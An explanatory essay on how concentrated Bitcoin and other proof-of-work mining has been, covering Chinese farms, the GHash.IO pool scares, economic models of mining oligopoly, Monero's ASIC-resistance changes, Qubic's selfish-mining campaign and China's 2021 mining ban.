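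One of the best-documented farms stood outside Ordos, in Inner Mongolia, among half-built factories left over from a failed coal boom. It opened in 2014, and Bitmain took it over a year later. When IEEE Spectrum visited in July 2017, the farm had about 21,000 machines, nearly all Antminer S9s, and about 4 percent of the network's hashrate. In August, Quartz reported 25,000 machines, including those in a building that mined litecoin, and a daily electricity bill of $39,000. At the subsidised price of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that bill implies an average draw of about 40 megawatts. Most of the electricity came from coal. The publisher Cindy Taylor reports that the local electricity company gave the farm a 30 percent discount, worth about $6 million a year on these figures.

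An S9 at Ordos earned about $10 a day and used $1.34 worth of electricity, not counting cooling. At the average British price, about five times as high, the same electricity would have cost $6.72. If earnings had stayed level, a buyer who paid $1,260 for the machine, roughly the average price in 2017, would have recovered the money in five months at Ordos and in more than a year in Britain. Earnings usually fell as the mining difficulty rose, so the British buyer might never have recovered it.

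Chinese farms were also close to their suppliers. Technicians at Ordos fixed simple faults on site and sent badly damaged machines to Bitmain's laboratories in Shenzhen. Foreign owners had to wait for shipping and customs. At the average growth in mining difficulty up to 2017, two extra weeks in transit reduced the number of bitcoins a new machine would mine in its lifetime by 12 percent.

The cheapest hydropower was seasonal. From June to September, heavy rain let dams in Sichuan and Yunnan generate more electricity than local customers could use. The researcher Alex de Vries told Fortune (2021) that miners moved their machines there from Xinjiang, then took them back in autumn to run on coal, a journey of up to 3,000 miles. He estimated that the two provinces' dams powered 80 percent of China's mining in the rainy months.

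Cheap power could also depend on local officials. In August 2020 Inner Mongolia's industry department told the regional power company to stop giving discounts to 21 farms, which it said had posed as big data and cloud computing companies. The Block (2020) reported that farms there were paying about 0.27 yuan per kilowatt-hour and that those 21 would likely pay 0.1 yuan more, a 37 percent increase.

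Miners built large farms outside China too. BitFury chose Iceland for its cool air, and in Georgia it cooled its machines by immersing them in liquid. In 2019 Bitmain built a site the size of three football fields in Rockdale, Texas. Another Fortune (2021) article describes Bitmain's rivalry with the German company Northern Data, which owned a nearby site, over whose site was the largest in the world.

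### GHash.IO reaches half the network

Miners large and small joined pools for a steadier income, and in 2014 one pool grew large enough to alarm them. GHash.IO charged no fee and belonged to CEX.IO, a company that also sold hashrate online. In January its share of the network jumped from 32 to 42 percent in 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2014), and forum users urged one another to leave. A day later its share had fallen to 38 percent, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack*.

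GHash.IO responded in a statement published in NewsBTC's *GHash.IO Releases Official Statement on 51% Hashing Power Threat*. It said 45 percent of its hashrate came from BitFury machines and 55 percent from independent miners. It promised not to accept new mining facilities, to let CEX.IO's customers use other pools, and to take "all necessary precautions" against reaching 51 percent.

These measures failed. The pool reached 47 percent on 8 June before falling back to 40, according to *Another 51% scare* (Pick, 2014). On 13 June, Hacking Distributed reported that the pool had found 51 percent of the blocks over 12 hours, and dismissed luck as an explanation because the period covered 72 blocks. But a pool with 45 percent of the hashrate would find at least 37 of 72 blocks about one time in six, so the evidence for a true majority was weaker than the post suggested.

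BitFury then took 1,500 TH/s out of the pool and promised to move more within 72 hours. CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014) put GHash.IO's share at that point at about 48 percent and the next-largest pool's at 11 percent. Finance Magnates observed that members had done little until the pool crossed the threshold. GHash.IO's share soon fell to 42 percent, and PYMNTS put it at about 31 percent in mid-July. Nobody reported that GHash.IO had misused its position that June.

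At a meeting in London in July, GHash.IO agreed to try to keep its share of the hashrate below 40 percent and to ask miners to move elsewhere if it reached that level. The participants found no permanent solution, according to CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*. Merchants commonly wait for six blocks before treating a payment as final, but Friedenbach (2014) pointed out in *Mining Hashrate Caps* that a pool with 40 percent of the hashrate would still have a 50 percent chance of reversing a payment after six blocks.

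A miner can leave a pool in a few minutes by changing a setting on each machine. But members who left GHash.IO gave up free service, while everyone who owned bitcoins shared the benefit of their leaving. Members also had reason to distrust the pool, since Hacking Distributed said it had previously used its hashrate to cancel losing bets at a gambling site. Some left after each scare, but the pool later grew back. In June, a single large owner could make a visible difference by leaving, so the check on the pool's power depended partly on another company having a lot of machines.

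Freedom to Tinker's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) compared a pool to a coalition, whose leader has power only while members stay. It added that a dishonest operator might use part of what it stole to pay members to stay.

A pool's operator also has less to lose from an attack than the owners of its machines do. Garratt and Hayes (2014), two economists at the New York Fed, calculated in *Bitcoin: How Likely Is a 51 Percent Attack?* that a group with 51 percent of the hashrate made about $434,000 a day after paying for electricity, and concluded that the group had little incentive to destroy that income by attacking Bitcoin. But if the group were a pool, the machines' owners would receive most of this money. A pool that charged no fee earned nothing directly from its independent members' mining, so the figure overstates what its operator would have risked.

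### Why a pool's share isn't ownership

Ovezik and colleagues count the hashrate people own separately from the hashrate they delegate to a pool. Bitmain's position in 2018 shows how much the two can differ. Arnosti and Weinberg reported in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018) that it took four pools that November to account for more than half of all blocks, and six to account for more than three-quarters. Those figures imply that the two largest pools together found between 25 and 42 percent of blocks. Bitmain ran the two largest pools in the first half of that year, so their combined share at its peak was probably towards the top of that range. In those six months, Bitmain's own machines earned less than 5 percent of what miners worldwide received.

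A farm's size can be just as misleading, because its machines may belong to many owners. Bitmain owned about 20 percent of the Ordos site, so its stake came to less than 1 percent of the network's hashrate. Many Chinese miners bought machines and paid a farm to house them, according to The China Project's *Bitcoin mining is still huge in China despite new ban in Inner Mongolia* (2021). Worldcrunch describes a farm whose clients, some on the other side of the world, watched their machines remotely and called the staff when something went wrong. These owners could choose which pool their machines joined, although the farm could cut the machines off.

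In early 2021 the four largest Chinese pools, F2Pool, Poolin, AntPool and Huobi Pool, had just over half of the world's hashrate, while China alone had more than 100,000 miners. Pool shares can also understate how concentrated ownership is. A commenter on Freedom to Tinker's post pointed out that someone with a majority of the hashrate could easily disguise it by running several pools or mining outside a pool.

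### Why small cost differences could leave few miners

Arnosti and Weinberg built a model to explain why ownership itself might concentrate. Miners compete for a fixed reward R. A miner who buys hashrate q, at a cost of c per unit, receives a share of the reward equal to its share of the total hashrate Q:

profit = R × q/Q − c × q

Buying one more unit raises both q and Q, so it adds R × (Q − q)/Q² to the miner's income. The miner keeps buying until this equals c. Rearranging gives its share of the network:

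q/Q = 1 − c × Q/R

Take three miners with unit costs of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Their shares must add up to 1, so

3 − 3.4 × Q/R = 1

which makes Q/R about 0.588. The shares are therefore 41, 35 and 24 percent. The cheapest miner doesn't take the whole market because each new machine reduces the income of the machines it already has. A fourth miner will enter only if its unit cost is below R/Q, which is 1.7 here.

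In the model, a miner stays out if its cheaper rivals' cost advantages, each measured as a percentage of the miner's own costs, add up to 100 percent or more. An S9 bought for $1,260 and run for two years would cost about $2,240 in total with electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and $2,490 at 5 cents, a difference of 10 percent. Eleven owners paying 4 cents would be enough to exclude everyone paying 5.

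Economies of scale make the result more extreme. Arnosti and Weinberg represent them by dividing the reward in proportion to q raised to a power α, slightly greater than 1. A miner with share s then spends α × s × (1 − s) × R and earns s × R. To avoid a loss, it needs

s ≥ 1 − 1/α

so the market has room for at most α/(α − 1) miners, even if their costs are identical. With α at 1.05, doubling a miner's spending buys only 3.5 percent more per dollar, but no more than 21 miners can survive. With α at 1.1, the limit is 11. Established miners can even keep out a more efficient newcomer. In one of the paper's examples, with α at about 1.11, ten equal miners can exclude an eleventh whose costs are 9 percent lower.

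Bulk discounts on machines were too small to have this effect. If the 1.5 percent discount on 300 machines had grown smoothly with the size of the order, α would have been about 1.003, and the model would have allowed nearly 400 miners. Large miners would have needed other savings, such as cheaper power, for the model to predict only a few owners.

### What changes when miners can't expand freely

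Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, add a limit on growth. Cheap electricity usually comes through a contract for a fixed amount, so a miner who wants more has to pay more for it. They represent this with an extra cost that rises with the square of the miner's hashrate:

profit = R × q/Q − c × q − (γ/2) × q²

A larger γ means a tighter limit, and the share becomes

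q/Q = (1 − c × Q/R) / (1 + γ × Q²/R)

If γ is zero, this is Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, in which the size of the reward doesn't affect who mines or what share of the network each miner has, because everyone expands in proportion. With a capacity limit, a higher reward lets small miners gain on large ones, because the large ones have less room to grow.

In Capponi and colleagues' model, miners can also buy better machines from outside manufacturers. Each miner that upgrades closes the same fraction of the gap between its costs and those of the newest hardware, so the least efficient miners gain the most. Better machines can therefore spread the hashrate more evenly among miners and allow new ones to enter.

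The example of the same three miners shows how much the results depend on these assumptions. The cases with a capacity limit use R = 1 and γ = 5. In the unchanged case, these values make the cheapest miner's last unit of hashrate cost about 69 percent more than its first.

| What happens | Unit costs | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| No change, no capacity limit | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 41%, 35%, 24% |
| A new chip halves everyone's costs | 0.5, 0.55, 0.65 | 41%, 35%, 24% |
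| Only the cheapest miner gets the new chip | 0.5, 1.1, 1.3 | 66%, 24%, 10% |
| The other two close half the cost gap | 1.0, 1.05, 1.15 | 38%, 34%, 28% |
| No change in costs, capacity limit | 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 | 36%, 34%, 30% |
| Half the cost gap closed, capacity limit | 1.0, 1.05, 1.15 | 35%, 34%, 31% |

The models differ mainly in whether a low-cost miner can keep expanding at the same unit cost. But the table shows that even without a capacity limit, better hardware can reduce concentration if less efficient miners can use it to catch up, whereas the same chip gives the leader a majority if the leader gets it first.

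Capponi and colleagues fitted their model to Bitcoin between January 2020 and April 2021. They assumed 20 miners, with daily costs spread evenly from 3.6 cents per TH/s to the break-even point of 16.7 cents. Under their formula, the largest miner would have 10 percent of the hashrate, and it would take at least six miners to form a majority. With the same costs but no capacity limit, only four miners would survive, and the largest would have 42 percent. The limit has a large effect on the result, but they didn't measure it directly and instead chose the value of γ that made the model reproduce the network's actual hashrate.

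### What happened in practice

Capponi and colleagues tested whether miners expand in proportion to the reward, using data from 2017 to 2021. They compared the change in hashrate over three months with the change in the reward over the previous three. Their estimate implies that hashrate rose by about 25 percent after the reward stayed level and by about 52 percent after it doubled. Doubling the reward therefore made hashrate only about 22 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, although without capacity limits it should have made hashrate twice as high.

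But three months is a short time to expand, and when demand was high, Bitmain sold machines months before it could deliver them. Over several years, the limit is much harder to see. Between July 2017 and the period the model covers, the daily reward rose about 4.4-fold in dollars, and the best machines became 3.3 times as efficient. If hashrate had grown in proportion to both, it would have risen about 15-fold, but it rose about 20-fold, from 6 million to 120 million TH/s. Miners evidently found more power and more sites, though the total doesn't show whether these were existing owners or new ones.

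Figures on ownership are scarcer. A 2017 Cambridge survey, which both papers use, estimated that eleven large organisations had more than half of the hashrate. Arnosti and Weinberg see this as evidence of an oligopoly. With α at 1.05, their model predicts roughly eleven owners with half of the hashrate, but it also predicts that no miner would have less than 4.8 percent. Bitmain alone had more than 80,000 customers in the first half of 2018. Some may have mined as a hobby or misjudged their profits, but so many small owners fit better with a model in which large miners can't expand freely.

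Neither model includes hosting, which also helped small owners survive. Someone with ten machines couldn't negotiate with a power company, but could pay to keep them at a farm that had already done so. Economies of scale could therefore favour large farms without one person owning all the machines in them.

The network also grew far larger than a farm needed to be to buy cheap power. Garratt and Hayes estimated that all Bitcoin mining drew about 180 megawatts in November 2014, enough for 60 farms of 3 megawatts each. Even if every machine had been as efficient as the best available, the hashrate of 2020 and early 2021 would have required about 3,500 megawatts, enough for more than a thousand such farms. If most of the savings from size came from being large enough to buy power wholesale, this growth allowed many more owners to compete.

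Bitmain owned a far smaller share of the hashrate than Arnosti and Weinberg's formula would predict from its cost advantage. An S9 cost Bitmain about $560 to make in 2017. With electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, making one and running it for two years would have cost about $1,540, 31 percent less than a customer paid to buy and run one. By the formula, Bitmain should then have owned at least 31 percent of the hashrate. It probably owned less because it gave up a $1,260 sale for every machine it kept. Arnosti and Weinberg later extended their model to hardware production. According to Capponi and colleagues' summary, one miner in the extended model makes the machines and supplies all the others, which is much closer to what Bitmain did.

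Whether better hardware helps small miners depends on when they can get it. In the Cambridge surveys, small miners complained that they lacked the capital to keep upgrading and struggled to get the newest machines in time. Large buyers had negotiated early deliveries since the first ASICs. Whenever large buyers got a new model first, the network was closer to the case in the table where only the leader gets the new chip. Small miners had a better chance of catching up when makers had plenty of stock and cut their prices, as Bitmain did in 2018.

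## 2014 to 2025: cryptocurrencies designed to keep general-purpose hardware in use

Bitcoin's history alone can't show how concentrated mining would have become without ASICs. The closest comparison is with other cryptocurrencies whose designers tried to keep ordinary processors or graphics cards in use. Their miners also compete for a limited reward, and have the same reasons to look for cheap power and join pools. But the comparison is rough, because these coins are younger than Bitcoin, mostly much smaller, and produce blocks more often, which makes a small miner's income steadier. They also share hardware, so graphics card owners can switch between them in minutes.

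### Making ASICs less worthwhile

ASICs have such a large advantage at SHA-256 partly because it needs almost no memory. Litecoin's function, scrypt, fills about 128 kilobytes of memory with random-looking data and reads it back in an unpredictable order. This much memory fits on a chip beside the hashing circuits, so scrypt made ASICs less attractive but didn't rule them out. As early as 2014, a smaller coin, Vertcoin, switched from scrypt to another function to avoid ASICs, according to crypto.news' *Monero's Scheduled Upgrade to Soon Reveal the Extent of 'Secretive' ASIC Mining*.

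Other designers chained several hash functions together to make a specialised chip more expensive to develop. X11 uses eleven, and the Dash machines that Bitmain sold in 2017 were built for it. *Time-Variant Proof-of-Work Using Error-Correction Codes* (2020) reports that miners could also buy ASICs for two longer versions, X13 and X15.

Ethereum's function, Ethash, was harder to build specialised chips for. Each hash needs 64 pieces of data from random places in a table of more than a gigabyte, far too big to fit on a chip. Mining speed therefore depends on how fast separate memory chips can deliver data, and graphics cards already come with fast memory. Bitmain announced the first publicly known Ethash machine, the Antminer E3, in April 2018. Gerard wrote that it wasn't significantly more power-efficient than "a pile of graphics cards".

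| Function | Best-known coin | ASICs known by | Reported advantage over graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | Bitcoin | January 2013 | About 420-fold in energy, on the same process |
| Scrypt | Litecoin | About 2014 | 155-fold in total cost (modelled) |
| CryptoNight | Monero | March 2018 | About 40-fold in energy |
| Ethash | Ethereum | April 2018 | Slight at first |

The figures come from different comparisons, but heavier use of memory seems to have narrowed the gap between specialised chips and graphics cards. Monero's developers found that even a 40-fold advantage was enough to push graphics cards out.

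### Monero's hidden miners

Monero is a currency that conceals who paid whom. Its original proof-of-work function, CryptoNight, used about 2 megabytes of memory, which suited the fast cache inside a CPU. (Proof of work, or PoW, is the general name for puzzles like Bitcoin's.) *PoW change and key reuse* (dEBRYUNE and dnaleor, February 2018) announced that Monero would alter the function slightly twice a year. People mining with CPUs and graphics cards would only need new software, but an ASIC built for the old function would stop working. The announcement argued that so few companies could make ASICs that a government could order them to add a remote "kill-switch", or allow only licensed people to run the machines. Either would be much harder to do with general-purpose computers.

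A month later several companies, including Bitmain, abruptly offered CryptoNight machines for sale. HackerNoon's *Opportunistic investigation of Monero miners during March 2018 network update* (2018) pointed out that buyers wouldn't receive the machines until after the change. Bitmain's Antminer X3 computed 220,000 hashes a second using 550 watts. Kurokawa (2018), in *Forking for ASIC Resistance*, calculated that it was about 40 times as energy efficient as AMD's HD 7990, though that card dates from 2013.

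When the first change took effect on 6 April 2018, Monero lost almost half of its hashrate, about 500 million hashes a second. Roughly the same amount stayed on a version of the chain that kept the old function, as one would expect if the missing machines were ASICs. Kurokawa warned that nobody can tie hashrate to a type of machine with certainty. If the missing machines were all X3s, there were only about 2,300 of them, drawing 1.25 megawatts in total, and a single farm much smaller than the one at Ordos could have supplied almost half the network's hashrate.

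DSHR's Blog (2018) quotes Vorick, who had heard from unnamed sources that secret ASICs had been mining Monero since early 2017 and had held over half of its hashrate for almost a year. Monero's hashrate did rise more than twelvefold between March 2017 and February 2018, but the coin's price rose from about $12 to about $500 during 2017, which would have attracted many ordinary miners too.

Better evidence comes from nonces, the numbers miners change with each guess. Every nonce is equally likely to win, so winning nonces should be spread evenly, but some machines pick theirs in recognisable patterns. Coin Metrics' *State of the Network* (2019) found that such patterns appeared in Monero's blocks as the difficulty rose sharply, and vanished with the rule change of April 2018. After a second change that October, new patterns appeared within five months, apparently from a second generation of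 ASICs. These vanished when Monero changed the function a third time on 9 March 2019.

Just before that third change, a pseudonymous analyst estimated from the nonces that ASICs supplied 85.2 percent of the hashrate, CryptoSlate reported. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, found that the hashrate fell by about 70 percent in two days after the change. CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Plummets Over 80% After Hard Fork Curbs ASIC Mining* (2019) reported a fall of 83 percent. Some of the missing miners may have been late to update their software, and new miners probably joined once each graphics card was earning nearly three times as many coins. Still, the nonces and the falls in hashrate make a strong case that ASICs had taken over Monero mining twice.

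The attempt to keep mining open had therefore allowed a few undisclosed owners to control most of it. If a company had sold CryptoNight machines openly, Monero's developers would have changed the function and made the machines worthless, so it was more profitable to keep them secret and mine with them. Bitmain did not have this worry about Bitcoin, and sold its machines to tens of thousands of customers. Riccardo Spagni, a lead developer of Monero, told CoinDesk (2018) that "ultimately ASIC resistance is futile", but he wanted to keep resisting ASICs until they were as common as USB drives.

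The rule changes also caused problems. After the March 2019 change, blocks that should have taken two minutes took more than ten, and the network needed about 36 hours to recover. With less honest hashrate, an attacker needed fewer machines to gain a majority. Each change also required almost everyone to install software from the same developers, who could make any manufacturer's chips useless.

In November 2019 Monero switched to RandomX, which generates a new random program from each nonce. The miner has to run that program to get the hash. *Lattice* (2026), a proposal for another currency that uses RandomX, explains that the programs read unpredictably from a 2-gigabyte table, do arithmetic with fractions, and branch depending on their results. A chip that does all this efficiently has to copy most of a CPU, so specialising brings little gain. *SoK: Cryptojacking Malware* (2021) reports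 that RandomX eliminated ASICs from Monero. RandomX also made Monero attractive to criminals who mine on other people's computers, since they pay for neither the hardware nor the electricity.

### Pools on Ethereum and Bitcoin

Ethereum gives the best evidence on what pools did without ASICs. In *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks*, Gencer, Basu and colleagues (2018) compared it with Bitcoin over ten months from July 2016, well before Bitmain announced an Ethash ASIC. They counted the blocks each miner found per week, treating a pool as one miner. They identified miners by the names recorded in the blocks and merged names that belonged to the same operator.

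| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Largest miner's weekly share | Never above 21% | Never below 21% |
| Average share of the leaders | Top four: 53% | Top three: 61% |
| Miners holding 90% | 16 | 11 |

The curves that Gencer and colleagues fitted to the average shares imply Herfindahl-Hirschman scores of about 950 for Bitcoin and 1,490 for Ethereum. By the US Department of Justice's thresholds, Ethereum's pools were moderately concentrated and Bitcoin's were just below that level.

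Ethereum's miners had less reason to pool than Bitcoin's. A block took about 16 seconds, so a miner with 1/100,000 of the hashrate would have found one every 19 days on average, compared with 694 days on Bitcoin. But short intervals can favour large miners. When two miners find blocks at nearly the same time, one block is dropped from the chain, and a large pool can start building on its own block at once while everyone else waits to receive it. On a typical day, 6 to 10 percent of Ethereum's blocks were dropped this way, against less than 1 percent of Bitcoin's. Gencer and colleagues thought this might partly explain why Ethereum mining was more concentrated than Bitcoin mining.

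*Measuring Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum using Multiple Metrics and Granularities* (2021) also found that Bitcoin was less concentrated than Ethereum in 2019 on all three of its measures, though some people were mining Ethereum with ASICs by then. These studies show that a few pools can dominate a network without ASICs. Ethereum also differed from Bitcoin in age, size and block time, so the studies don't establish that ASICs made Bitcoin's pools less concentrated. They also don't measure who owned the graphics cards.

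### The case for hardware with no other use

ASICs may protect a network from attack even if they concentrate ownership of its machines. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, compares what an attacker with a majority of the hashrate could gain with what the attack would cost. An attacker using general-purpose computers pays for them only while the attack lasts, and can then rent them out, sell them or mine something else, whereas one using ASICs may be left with worthless machines if the attack destroys confidence in the coin.

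To see how much this matters, suppose miners compete until their costs equal their income. Let P be the reward for a block, μ the share of costs that goes on owning the hardware, and r the cost of capital over the time one block takes, including depreciation. Then

total value of the mining hardware = μ × P / r

Budish takes P as $250,000, μ as 0.4 and r as 0.0008 percent, or about 50 percent a year. The hardware is then worth $12.5 billion, close to the August 2023 cost of enough new Antminers to match the network. An outside attacker would have to buy at least that much equipment and would risk losing all of it. If the attacker could keep the equipment, the block reward in Budish's main example would have to be at least 5 percent of the attack's potential gain, so a reward of $250,000 would deter attacks worth up to $5 million. Counting the lost hardware raises this limit about 2,500-fold.

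ASICs are also hard to replace with rented computers. Budish estimates that all the machines in Amazon's cloud business would together provide about 0.05 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate.

Budish doesn't find this protection very reassuring, because it works only if an attack makes the coin collapse, which would ruin its honest owners too. Someone who had bet on a fall in the price might want a collapse. Traders held about $24 billion of bitcoin futures in April 2024, roughly twice the value of the hardware. An attacker who already mined would also need to risk only about half as much equipment as an outsider. If mining rewards fell so far that owners switched off most of their ASICs, an attacker could use the idle machines cheaply, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Budish's argument.

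### Attacks on coins mined with graphics cards

Several attacks fit Budish's argument. Attacks on Bitcoin Gold, a version of Bitcoin made for graphics cards, replaced 16 to 22 blocks, or roughly two and a half to four hours of payments. Attacks on Ethereum Classic, a smaller offshoot of Ethereum that used the same hash function, replaced 140 to 7,000 blocks.

But Ethereum relied heavily on graphics cards until it gave up mining in 2022, and Budish counts it among the major coins that nobody had successfully attacked. The smaller coins were easier targets because machines that could overwhelm them were already in use elsewhere. A coin mined with ASICs can have the same weakness. In *Qubic attack on Monero*, on a developers' forum, Zawy (2025) argued that ASICs don't make a coin secure if their owners can make a good profit on another coin. By this reasoning, Bitcoin's ASICs protect Bitcoin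 but leave a small coin that also uses SHA-256 exposed to anyone with a modest share of them.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Zawy was writing about Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside tasks. In August 2025 Qubic had them mine Monero. It sold the coins they mined, used some of the money to buy back and destroy its own token, and paid the miners bonuses. It then announced a "51% takeover". Coin Metrics' *Monero's Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* describes how Qubic replaced six blocks of Monero's chain, and attributes the large effect of one group's incentives to Monero's low hashrate.

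Qubic probably never had a lasting majority of Monero's hashrate. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4 percent, using patterns in the data, records collected by Monero users, and keys that Qubic published each week. Qubic's share passed 50 percent in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a day or a week. Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour, so a pool with 35 percent of the hashrate would find at least half of them about one hour in 15 by luck.

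Deshe also disputed the takeover in *The Qubic Minority Report*. He thought Qubic had at least 28 percent of the hashrate during the attack and probably more than 30. His estimate is compatible with Lee and Kim's lower average, since they found shares of 32 to 38 percent in the first seven of the ten periods when Qubic seemed to be withholding blocks.

Withholding blocks, or selfish mining, doesn't require a majority. The miner keeps a new block secret and starts on the next one while everyone else works on the old chain. If the others start to catch up, the miner publishes its longer chain and their work is wasted. Sometimes both sides have a block at the same height, and the other miners must choose which to build on. In Qubic's case they almost never chose Qubic's. A selfish miner in that position, with a fraction α of the hashrate, should receive this share of the blocks in the chain:

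share = (4α²(1 − α)² − α³) / (1 − α − 2α² + α³)

With 40 percent of the hashrate, the miner would get 48 percent of the blocks, and with a third it would break even. Qubic averaged 28.3 percent of the hashrate across the ten periods, for which the formula gives 24.6 percent of the blocks. It got 25.8 percent, possibly because it didn't follow the standard strategy consistently and won more ties in some periods than the formula assumes.

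Slower blocks later lowered Monero's difficulty, which let Qubic recover part of the loss. Including the intervals after each period, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the 11,505 or so expected from honest mining. At Monero's reward of 0.6 coins a block and the prices of those months, the missing blocks were worth only $65,000 to $95,000, not counting whatever Qubic spent on attracting miners. Lee and Kim suggest that the publicity may have benefited Qubic, though its token's price fell 43 percent over the period.

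The low cost fits Budish's argument, because the miners could return to other work with their computers undamaged. But Monero's price ended only 1 percent lower, so ASICs would have kept their value too. ASICs also don't stop a pool from attracting other people's machines, as GHash.IO had shown on Bitcoin. ASICs would have helped more if Qubic had brought in computers that weren't already mining Monero. Deshe noted that it's impossible to tell from the block data whether Qubic did this or existing miners switched to its pool.

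Monero's users then debated how to prevent another campaign. Morton reports in *Monero debates security overhaul after Qubic mining threat* that one option was merge mining, in which miners use the same work to earn two currencies. Zawy objected to merge mining with Bitcoin because it would leave the smaller coin open to attack by Bitcoin's miners. Lee and Kim discuss rules that would make nodes less willing to accept blocks published late. These could make withholding blocks less profitable, but they wouldn't stop a pool from paying for a majority of the hashrate.

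## 2021 to 2026: China's ban, American farms and the conversion of mines to AI

In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, the national cabinet, announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Until then some local governments had attracted miners with cheap electricity and tax breaks. Within days the mining pool BTC.TOP said it was withdrawing from China and the mining farm operator HashCow said it would stop buying machines, according to Fortune (2021).

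China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to about 46 percent in April 2021, so the 75 percent that Fortune reported was out of date. Cambridge Judge Business School, whose researchers collected the data, pointed out that the decline had started well before the crackdown. If the government had seized every mining machine in the country in September 2019, it would have had about three times the hashrate of the rest of the network. In April 2021 it would have had slightly less than half of the total. But the authorities wanted the machines switched off, and there is no sign that they tried to mine with them.

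### Cutting off the power

The government enforced the ban mainly through electricity companies. An order obtained by the South China Morning Post in June required the state grid company in Sichuan to cut off 26 suspected mining firms by that Sunday. Electricity suppliers also had to check their other customers, disconnect any miners they found at once, and report the results within days. The order came at the start of the rainy season, when miners normally moved to Sichuan for its surplus hydropower.

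The 26 firms were the ones that had tried to work with the government by registering and moving into approved industrial zones, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The article predicted that the order would have less effect on smaller farms, which bought electricity privately from small power plants.

In September, China's economic planning agency and ten other authorities issued a national notice that banned new mining projects, forbade power companies to supply miners, and ruled out financial support for new projects, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Local governments' energy-saving records were also judged partly on how well they enforced the ban on new projects, so officials who had once offered miners discounts now had a reason to look for them. Chinese courts then refused to uphold mining contracts,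 so people who kept their machines in another company's farm could no longer count on a judge to enforce the agreement.

The network's hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Such a loss lengthens the average wait for a block to 16 minutes until the difficulty resets, and makes the network easier to attack. Even so, an attacker who restarted every idle machine in China would have had only 38 percent of the combined hashrate, less than a majority.

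The network's hashrate fell to a daily low of 57 exahashes a second (EH/s) on 27 June. One exahash is a million trillion hashes. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that hashrate was back to 194 EH/s by 21 December, about six months later and close to its level before the ban, and that it reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. The daily low exaggerates the fall, because analysts infer hashrate from the number of blocks miners find, and luck can easily move one day's figure by 10 percent.

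The difficulty rule helped the recovery. Once the difficulty had adjusted to a 38 percent loss of computing power, every machine still running earned 61 percent more bitcoins than before. This gave owners in other countries a strong reason to buy the machines that Chinese farms could no longer use, if they could find somewhere to run them.

### Where the machines went

Cambridge's mining map, the best-known evidence on where Bitcoin is mined, shows China's share dropping to zero in July and August 2021, then jumping to 22 percent in September.

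| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The first three columns come from Cambridge, which stopped updating its map after January 2022. The last comes from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), published by the mining services company Luxor.

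The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance relied on a few pools that recorded the internet addresses of members' machines and passed on totals for each country. Its *Methodology* says these pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and that pools formerly based in China dominated the sample. Miners can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their connections appear to come from somewhere else. The data showed Germany and Ireland with several percent of the world's hashrate between them, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

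VPNs probably also explain China's sudden return. Its September hashrate of 30.5 EH/s would need roughly 1,250 megawatts at about 41 J/TH, the average efficiency Cambridge's model gives for mid-2022. That is about 30 farms the size of the one at Ordos, too many to build in secret within a month. Cambridge's researchers concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped, and had used foreign connections until they felt safe enough to switch back to local ones.

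Some of the hashrate attributed to other countries in the summer of 2021 was therefore probably still in China. Rauchs had taken a 20 percent rise in world hashrate over July and August as a sign that Chinese machines were running again abroad, and some surely were. American mining grew quickly, from 43 EH/s in August to 71 in January, but it had already risen by two-thirds in the first half of 2021, before most Chinese machines could have arrived.

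Kazakhstan was an early destination for miners leaving China, but it couldn't supply enough electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts followed, then a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022, higher taxes and a crackdown on unregistered farms. By mid-2026, Luxor estimated the country's hashrate at about 15 EH/s.

Luxor combines pool data with records of machine sales and firmware use, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Because Luxor runs a pool and sells machines and firmware, it sees parts of the market that Cambridge's map missed, but its data probably covers its own customers best. Its estimates are also hard for outsiders to check.

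By those estimates, mining in China remains very large. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports Luxor's figure for late 2025 as 145 EH/s, or 14 percent of the network. The figure had fallen to about 115 EH/s by mid-2026, which Philpot attributes to enforcement in Xinjiang. Even 115 EH/s is about as much as all the world's miners produced in early 2020, and at the average efficiency of 2024 it would draw more than 3,000 megawatts. Local power companies and officials could hardly be unaware of a load that size, so if Luxor is even roughly right, some of them must be tolerating it.

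The ban showed that a government can remove more than a third of the network in a month but can't easily keep miners out for good. The machines were small enough to move, buyers abroad wanted them, and a miner needs only electricity and a modest internet connection.

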